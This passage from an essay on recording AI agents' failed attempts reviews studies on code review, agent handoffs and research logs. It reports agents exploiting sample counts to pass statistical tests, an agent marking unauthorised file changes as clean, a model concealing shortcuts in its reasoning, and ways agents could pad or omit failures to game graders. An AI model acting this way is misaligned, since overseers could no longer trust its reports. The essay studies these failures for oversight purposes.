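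It is difficult to remove every trace of a failed attempt from a log. If the researchers delete the log entries about a failed cache but leave a later message that says "without the cache, the tests pass again", the reviewer can work out what happened. The researchers would have to remove such references too, and have a second person check that the remaining log still makes sense. Runs in which the failed attempt took up a few consecutive steps would be the easiest to start with.

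Before any reviews begin, the researchers should also mark which reference comments concern the code or the rule involved in a failed attempt. If failures help in the way the FastAPI case suggests, most of the gain from C over B should be in those comments. A similar gain across all comments would suggest another explanation, such as the reviewer working harder when it sees that a task was difficult.

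Detecting a small effect would require repeated reviews. A difference of two percentage points in recall is about 18 of the 882 comments, and recall from the diff alone varied by more than that when Luo and colleagues repeated a review. The study should also count wrong comments, which their experiment did not.

### What reviewers can learn from an undone edit

Finding bugs is only one part of code review. Estes and colleagues list eleven questions that reviewers have about a change and use published studies to assess which ones a trajectory could answer. Seven of the questions come from earlier research on 900 review discussions, and the other four recur in studies of AI-written code. The researchers judge that a trajectory directly answers only one, which is where the change came from (the agent, model and instructions that produced it). It can't show whose specialist knowledge the review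 needs. It helps with most of the other questions, but the reviewer still has to interpret it.

Failed runs and reverted edits bear on several of these questions:

| Reviewer's question | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Would another solution be better? | Edits that the agent undid, and the checks that followed them |
| Was the change necessary? | A failure that the agent observed before its first edit |
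| Did the agent test the change properly? | Changes that the agent made to a test between two runs of it |
| Is the work complete? | Requirements the agent never acted on, or a run that ended at a time or step limit |
| Should the team split the change into smaller ones? | Separate rounds of reproducing a problem, editing the code and testing it |

The first question depends most on abandoned work. In the search function example, a reviewer who would have preferred a cache can see from the log that the agent tried one and that it returned outdated results.

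Estes and colleagues classify this question as partly answered for two reasons. The agent may have forgotten to clear the cache when the data changed, and a better cache might beat the rewritten loop. The log also covers only the alternatives the agent thought of, so if it never considered an index, the log contains no evidence about one.

An agent may write a test, see it fail, loosen the condition and see it pass. If the test is new, the diff contains only the looser version, so a reviewer can't tell that the code failed the stricter one. The agent may have had a good reason for the change, such as a mistake in the original condition, but the reviewer can't ask about it without knowing it happened.

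When a person writes the code, reviewers can get much of this information by asking them. Reviewers can ask an agent too, but they would need the log to check its answer.

### When recorded failures mislead a reviewer

More evidence can also lead a reviewer to reject good work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models judge patches (proposed code changes) written by stronger agents. Their main set had 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve problems in Python projects. Official tests, hidden from the agent, showed that 101 were faulty, and 76 of those lacked some of the required behaviour.

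The reviewers could accept a patch, reject it or say that they were uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured the shares of faulty and correct patches that each reviewer rejected. When reviewers saw only the patch, they accepted almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, accepted all nine patches with missing behaviour in the first set of examples.

None of the six reviewers reached its best balance between catching faulty patches and accepting correct ones when it had the full log. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, caught only 17% of the patches with missing behaviour when it had the full log.

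The researchers then organised the evidence into notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible problems, without checking whether the problems were real. With these notes, GPT-4.1 caught 10 of 11 faulty patches in the first set of examples but also rejected 18 of 21 correct ones.

A case from the web framework Django shows why such notes can lead a reviewer to the right verdict for a poor reason. The agent had to make a filter accept only True and False, so it wrote a check that rejected anything not equal to one of the two. In Python the number 1 is equal to True, so the filter still accepted it. The agent also tried to run its new test, but one command was blocked and another ran no tests, and the agent finished anyway.

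Llama 3.1 8B accepted this patch when it saw only the diff, was uncertain with the full log, and rejected it with the notes. The notes contained a hint about the real bug, but also a warning that the log had failures with no later success. Notes on correct patches had similar warnings, and with such notes the model rejected about three-quarters of the correct patches in the main set.

In another case, an agent wrote a correct patch for a PHP tool but could not test it because its environment had no copy of the test program. The notes listed several test commands that had failed for this reason, so the failures were not evidence of whether the patch worked. A person might see this at once from an error message such as "no such file or directory", but a reviewer who sees only the word "failed" may not.

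In a follow-up test, Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 41 of 53 correct patches, even though it could see that they had passed the official tests. In one example, it relied on the agent's own failed test command, although its instructions told it to treat the official result as decisive. Most of the reviewers did much better when they had official results, and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches in a separate set correctly. But a team reviewing new work does not have official test results.

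A log of failed attempts is useful in review only if somebody establishes why each attempt failed. Guo and colleagues had their automatic reviewer count an error against a patch only if the patch had caused it. Without that rule, the reviewer rejected four of five correct patches during development because of an unrelated error. Drug laboratories face the same problem when they decide whether a failed result reflects the batch or the test.

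The agent's own explanation may not be enough. Estes and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI checkers that read trajectories became better at choosing between patches, but the agent's reasoning could also mislead them. The reviewer treated the cattrs message as a claim to test and found a bug, but a more trusting reviewer could have taken it as assurance that custom functions still worked.

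Luo and colleagues' results contradict those of Guo and colleagues less than they appear to. Luo and colleagues measured how many known problems a reviewer found and did not count false alarms, which were the main drawback in the study by Guo and colleagues. The reviewers also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol could run code, so it could turn an old failure into a new test, as it did with FastAPI. Guo and colleagues used older models in their main comparisons, and these could only read the evidence and had to guess whether a failure still mattered.

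They also gave GPT-4.1 tools in a small trial with 60 patches, but it ran less than one command per patch on average. It reached a decision on only about half of the patches.

### Human reviewers

The reviewers in all of these experiments were AI models. That makes the results relevant to current practice. Estes and colleagues cite research showing that most pull requests by agents receive no review, and that other agents often review the rest. The results are a weaker guide to how people would use the same evidence. A person might notice a missing test program more easily than a small model does, but would probably read even less of a long log.

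Estes and colleagues plan an experiment in which human reviewers see the diff alone, the raw trajectory or a short set of extracted evidence. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. They will also record how long the reviews take, how well reviewers understand the change, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. If they added a fourth group that saw the same extracted evidence without the reverted edits and failed runs, they could also measure what reviewers miss when an agent leaves those out.

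## Attempt records that a later worker can use

The person or agent who continues a piece of work needs the record of failed attempts to decide what to try next, whereas a reviewer uses it to judge the finished work. The record can save a successor hours, but it can also narrow the range of ideas the successor considers, and some models perform worse just because old errors are in their context. Its usefulness depends on how the writer described the failures and how much of the record the successor reads.

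### What agents gained from earlier attempts

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose publishing research as a package of files for agents, including a record of dead ends. They tested it on tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning engineering with thousands of stored agent runs. On 35 questions about what earlier runs had tried and learned, an agent with the package scored 81.4%, while an agent with the official code and a paper-style account of the official solution scored 15.7%. The second agent had no source for most of the answers, so the result mainly shows that agents can find failures in the package once someone has recorded them.

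In a harder test, agents tried to improve on the official solution to five tasks. Each agent had up to eight hours and $50. One had the paper-style account, and the other had the package, which included dead ends and partial successes from earlier runs. Liu and colleagues removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

The agent with the package made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On one of these, the other agent tried a method that the package listed as a dead end. It started 19 minutes into the run and gave the method up when it visibly failed. By 350 minutes it had forgotten the failure and tried the method again.

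On the other two tasks, the agent with the package lost its lead. One task was to speed up a program that computes running totals. The agent with the package kept to a design recommended in the record. The other agent, which had no record to follow, noticed that it could compress the input to eight bits per number, an idea that did not appear in any earlier run in the record. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the package won both. They infer that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent would not have found by itself.

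Each comparison plots one run per agent, so chance may explain some of these results. The package also contained positive advice, and its largest head start, nine minutes against 395, came from a recommended method rather than a warning. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value of recorded failures.

Earlier attempts can also guide new ones without being shown to the agent. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected coding runs for training other models, starting with five independent attempts at each of 300 programming problems. On 212 problems all five failed, and the failed attempts mostly changed the same files. The average overlap between two attempts' lists of files was 0.84, where 1 means identical lists. The agents were not spreading their efforts widely, but this does not show that they repeated the same mistake, because the fault may well be in those files.

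SWE-Trail searches old attempts for points where the agent should consider more than one next step in a new run. On one problem, the agent had edited the code in every failed attempt and then kept reading files without running any tests. When a new run reached the same situation, SWE-Trail prompted the agent for several possible next actions, tried two of them briefly from the same saved state, and continued with the one that ran the tests.

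Li and colleagues then trained a model on the new runs. It solved 65.67% of the tasks in a multilingual benchmark, compared with 63.33% for a model trained on the independent attempts. When the software used the same procedure without the old attempts, the result was 63.44%. The old attempts therefore seem to have added about 2.2 points on this benchmark and 0.9 on a second. The 95% confidence intervals for both gains include zero (−0.2 to 4.6 and −0.8 to 2.5), so the evidence that the old attempts helped is suggestive at best.

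Failures were most useful alongside successes. The software collected 16 more successful runs with the history than without it. Of these, 13 came from the 51 problems on which some earlier attempts had succeeded and others had failed, and three came from problems on which all earlier attempts had failed. A success shows where a failed attempt went wrong, which may not be clear from five similar failures.

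Li and colleagues also tried giving the agent advice based on the old attempts. A model trained on the runs with advice did worse than one trained on independent attempts, by 1.3 points on one benchmark and 2.8 on the other. It may have learned to rely on advice it didn't have during the test. This is a reason to be careful about training on such runs, but it isn't evidence that the advice would harm an agent that still had it.

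### Handing over the log, a summary or only the files

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues switched models partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. The second model always received the edited files. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points and counting only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

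| What the second model received with the files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full trajectory | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| A summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Neither | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| (Weak model alone, for comparison) | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
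| (Strong model alone, for comparison) | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

Strong models did best without the weak model's trajectory, while weak models did worst without the strong model's. The summary was never the worst of the three options, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how capable the next worker will be.

The full trajectory also cost more than the summary, averaging $1.61 per task against $0.75 when the stronger Claude model took over. Discarding all the weak model's work, including its files, and starting again with the strong model cost $0.90 per task and solved more tasks than any handover.

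A weak model's trajectory contains its reasoning and unfinished plans as well as its failed attempts, and Ganz and colleagues did not separate them. They asked for a summary of what the agent had done but didn't mention failures. A summary that listed each failed attempt with its cause might have worked better than either the log or the general summary, but they didn't test one.

### When old errors cause new ones

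Some of the harm may come from the errors themselves. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a text simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of error-free runs but only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks produce more errors, so this difference alone doesn't show that the errors did any harm.

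To test that, Wang and colleagues continued the same unfinished runs with different histories. They added one to three invalid actions with their error messages to one version, and the same amount of neutral text to another. The errors reduced the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. The invalid actions changed nothing and taught the model little, so the result may not apply to an informative failed experiment.

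*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models kept working correctly for longer when they could see only their most recent turns, which hid many of their earlier mistakes. Hiding older turns works only if the task doesn't depend on them, but a record of failed attempts is useful because later work does depend on earlier attempts.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, offers an explanation for one kind of harm. He measured how likely a model was to write a tool call before it failed, and how likely it was to write the same call again after the harness had added the failure to its context:

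G = log p(call, before the failure) − log p(call, after the failure)

If the model learns from the error, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models. When the models could choose among four calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The models were still much more likely to repeat the call, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text. The models were mostly copying that text, and the error message had too little influence to stop them.

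The best change to the context was to replace the call with a description of what had gone wrong, which removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting it made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, which may copy less. Either way, a record can easily reduce the risk of copying by describing the failed attempt in words and linking to the log for the exact command. A successor can then learn about the failure without seeing the command itself.

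### Tables, trees and research packages

The simplest attempt record is a results table. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used one in autoresearch, a project in which an agent repeatedly tries to improve a small language model's training program. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's instruction file covers what the agent should do, what it must not change and when it should stop. The lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch* lists the steps:

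1. The agent edits the training program and saves a version.
2. It runs the program for five minutes and sends the output to a log file.
3. It extracts the score or, after a crash, reads the end of the log and may attempt a repair.
4. It adds a row to the results table.
5. If the score improved, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the last version it kept.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* lists the possible labels as keep, discard and crash, the same three that Shin's economics loop uses. The row matters because each run overwrites the previous log file, and reverting to the last good version removes the discarded code from the working files.

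A score from one short run shows only that a change did not help on that run, in that version of the program. Garry's List claims more than such scores can establish when it reproduces a chart of 83 autoresearch experiments with 15 kept improvements and says the agent "correctly discarded" the rest.

A tree also records the order of events. *XScientist* (2026) describes a graph in which each point is an experiment and each line leads to an experiment that developed from it. The graph can include bugs, repairs and discarded branches, so a later worker can see which version of the program the agent was using when an idea failed, or whether the agent changed the measure of success midway. Software checks that the lines lead to real points and that the counts agree, but it can't find a branch that the research system never recorded.

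Liu and colleagues propose a package that combines such a tree with the claims, the code and the raw results. An entry for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. At the end of each session, an agent reads the conversation, the tool output and the code changes, and writes the entries. It labels each entry as coming from the user or the AI, and an AI's suggestion keeps its label until the user confirms it.

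Linked records make some contradictions easy to find. Liu and colleagues added a claim to each of 23 packages, recommending an approach that the same package listed as a dead end. An AI auditor found all 23. But if the agent omits a failed approach from the tree, the auditor has no record of the failure to check the claim against.

It matters who writes the record. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) ran 18 models on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To claim a new best result, an agent had to use a script that trained the model eight times from fixed seeds and logged the exact code and all eight results. The company added restrictions like these after agents in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test or stopped runs too early.

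An agent's records of its own work can be wrong. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that checked after each block of tasks whether any file had changed without permission. Its instructions were to record every such change and stop. It recorded changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four, and it marked some other unauthorised changes as clean. The study covers nine pieces of work, all run by Abdo and Brom, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

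| Record | Who writes it | What it keeps about a failure | How somebody could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results table in autoresearch | The agent | Score, label and a short description | Skip a row, or label a poor result as a crash |
| Tree in *XScientist* | The research system | The failed version and its place in the search | Omit a branch |
| Package by Liu and colleagues | An agent, with some confirmation by the user | Hypothesis, way of failing and lesson | Add trivial dead ends, or a lesson that no test supports |
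| Script log by Prime Intellect | The harness | Exact code and every score | Try candidates outside the script first |

Padding is a particular risk if reviewers take dead ends as a sign of honesty. Liu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers whether a package contains any dead ends, because a tree without them may leave out failed attempts. An agent could pass that check by recording a few trivial failures.

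In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) list five ways an agent could pad its record to look like a better researcher. It could state many trivial hypotheses, present tool output as its own insight, cite its earlier notes as evidence, admit errors without changing the work, or avoid any prediction that might prove wrong. Their main defence is to give credit only for statements that link to an action in the log. They have not yet tested this defence on agents trained to raise their scores.

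Every entry in an attempt record should link to a logged step, which makes invented failures easy to detect. To detect omitted failures, software can compare the number of entries with the number of runs that the harness started.

### Causes and wrong verdicts

Shi and colleagues also set a minimum for what an agent should do after a failure. They scored 119 existing runs on how the agents handled evidence. When a result contradicted one of its research ideas, an agent got credit if it successfully repaired the idea or stated why it had failed. Writing only that it "did not work" earned no credit. On a group of tasks in which agents trained small language models, average scores for the five agent models with enough data ranged from 43% to 67%, so a successor would often find neither a repair nor a reason.

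A stated cause can still be wrong, as in the silent audio case, where the agent blamed a browser function without evidence. An entry should therefore separate what the agent observed ("the output was silent") from what it suspects but has not tested ("the function returns no audio data").

The agent may even be wrong about whether the attempt failed. For two sets of tasks, Shi and colleagues could compare the agents' verdicts with the logged results of their experiments:

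| How the agent read the result | Chip design: share that beat the run's best so far | Training speed: share that beat the run's best so far |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 29% | 16% |
| No improvement | 20% | 1% |
| No verdict stated | 31% | 3% |

In chip design, one in five of the experiments that agents judged to be no improvement was better than every earlier experiment. The grader was hidden, so the agents had to rely on their own judgement, which may explain why they did so poorly. On training speed, the agents almost never dismissed a real improvement, so rechecking the experiments they discarded would rarely find one. These figures are rough because they come from only 150 experiments across all tasks.

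Noise can also make an agent discard a good idea. Suppose a new configuration is truly one point more accurate than the current one, and each score has a typical error of 1.45 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 test questions. If the errors are independent, the better configuration will score lower about 31% of the time. If the agent averages three scores for each configuration, using new questions every time, this falls to 20%.

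The risk is greater late in a search. If the current best score is the highest of 20 equally good configurations, luck has raised it by about 2.7 points on average. A new configuration that is truly one point better will then fail to beat it about 85% of the time. An agent can reduce this problem by rescoring the current best on new questions before comparing anything with it. A reader needs the number of repeats for both scores to judge how strong the evidence for a discard was.

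Prime Intellect found that weaker models often gave up on whole families of ideas after testing one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried old failures after the program had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retrying a setting under a new recipe, and Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

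A negative result therefore covers only the recipe in which the agent tested the idea. An agent should still be selective about what it retries, because in the chip-design tasks the fourth and later tries of an idea made up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real gain. Better candidates for retrying are ideas that an agent dropped after a single noisy test or tested in a version of the program that has since changed.

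### A model entry

The failed cache from the earlier example can show what a useful entry contains. Suppose it returned outdated results because nothing cleared it when the data changed.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make search faster without changing its results | Agent |
| Change | Added a 12-line cache of earlier answers, with no rule for clearing it | Agent, with the exact edit from the harness |
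| Result | One test failed because search returned an old answer after the data changed. Nobody measured the speed. | Harness for the test output, agent for the explanation |
| Number of repeats | One version, one run of the tests | Harness |
| Reason for stopping | Rewriting the loop looked simpler. The agent did not try clearing the cache. | Agent |
| Scope of the conclusion | Rules out this cache, but not caching in general. Reopen if the new loop is too slow. | Agent, and a reviewer can correct it |
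| Link to the log | Steps 1 to 3 | Harness |

A results table usually lacks the reason for stopping and the scope. Without them, the entry would be "cache: discard", and a later worker might reasonably conclude that caching doesn't work here, not realizing that the obvious next version is untested.

The condition for reopening comes from the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, in which each decision record lists the discarded alternatives and an observable event that should prompt a review. The condition also separates closed approaches from paused ones, a distinction that can be hard to make when following the National Cancer Institute's advice against the word "abandoned". Liu and colleagues suggest recording which class of model made each finding, because a stronger model may succeed where a weaker one failed.

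For a noisy experiment, the agent should record the result as a number with its typical error, along with what it compared the result with. "Scored 70.8%, against 71.5% for the current best, one run each on the same 1,000 questions" is enough for a later worker to see that the test gave little evidence about which version is better.

The report itself needs only one sentence, such as "A cache returned out-of-date results because nothing cleared it; I did not test clearing it (steps 1 to 3)." Even a short report has room for this if it includes only material attempts.

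### What complete records cost

Complete records take time and money to read. Shi and colleagues needed a median of 652 language model calls to analyse one run. When Li and colleagues increased the history from five to ten attempts per problem, the processing beyond the ordinary runs used 66% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The trained model improved by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

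People can read far less than agents can. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that long agent logs may be illegible to human experts. If a field relied mainly on records made for agents, people might be unable to oversee the research properly, which would matter most in sensitive areas.

Logs can also contain things that nobody should publish. If an agent opens a settings file with a password in it, the password ends up in the log, and so do any patient records, customer code or unpublished manuscripts the agent reads. Failed attempts may expose more of this material, because an agent that can't find the cause of an error tends to open more files. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet have fine-grained control over who can read the tree of attempts. Software can remove passwords in a known format, but it will probably miss a confidential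 idea written in ordinary prose.

Incentives are harder to fix. If a manager or grader treats a long list of failures as a sign of poor work, agents and their developers have a reason to shorten the list. An agent could call a failed experiment "debugging", much as some drug companies ran real samples as instrument checks. It could also attempt only what it expects to succeed, which would produce a clean record but little new knowledge. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it described a training run in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more common. A penalty on recorded failures could have a similar effect.

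Rewarding the disclosure rate instead of a low number of failures would help, but only if the list of attempts comes from the harness. An agent that controlled the list could raise its rate by leaving attempts out. In the earlier example, the report mentioned two of seven material attempts, a rate of 29%. If the agent kept four of the other five out of the log, its rate would rise to two out of three, or 67%, although the reader would learn nothing more.

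The researchers who audited papers generated by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 proposed that journals require full logs and code with AI-generated manuscripts. The best argument for this is that nobody can check a short extract for omissions without the full log, and an agent that leaves an experiment out of its paper could leave it out of the extract too. The argument for short extracts is that people may not read anything longer. Even AI code reviewers gained little from a full log until they had organised it.

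A journal could ask for both and use them differently. Authors would deposit the full log, with confidential material removed and each removal marked, and submit an extract with one row per run. Reviewers would read the extract. An editor's assistant would pick some runs at random from the harness's list and look for each in the extract. If the extract omits a share q of the runs and there are many of them, the chance that a sample of k runs includes at least one omission is

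1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a fifth of the runs are missing, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% are missing, the chance is 18%, so the check would discourage authors from leaving out many runs but would probably miss a single hidden failure. It would also miss any experiment that the authors ran in a separate session and never deposited. To close that gap, someone other than the authors, such as the model provider or the institution that pays for the computing, would have to keep the list of sessions.
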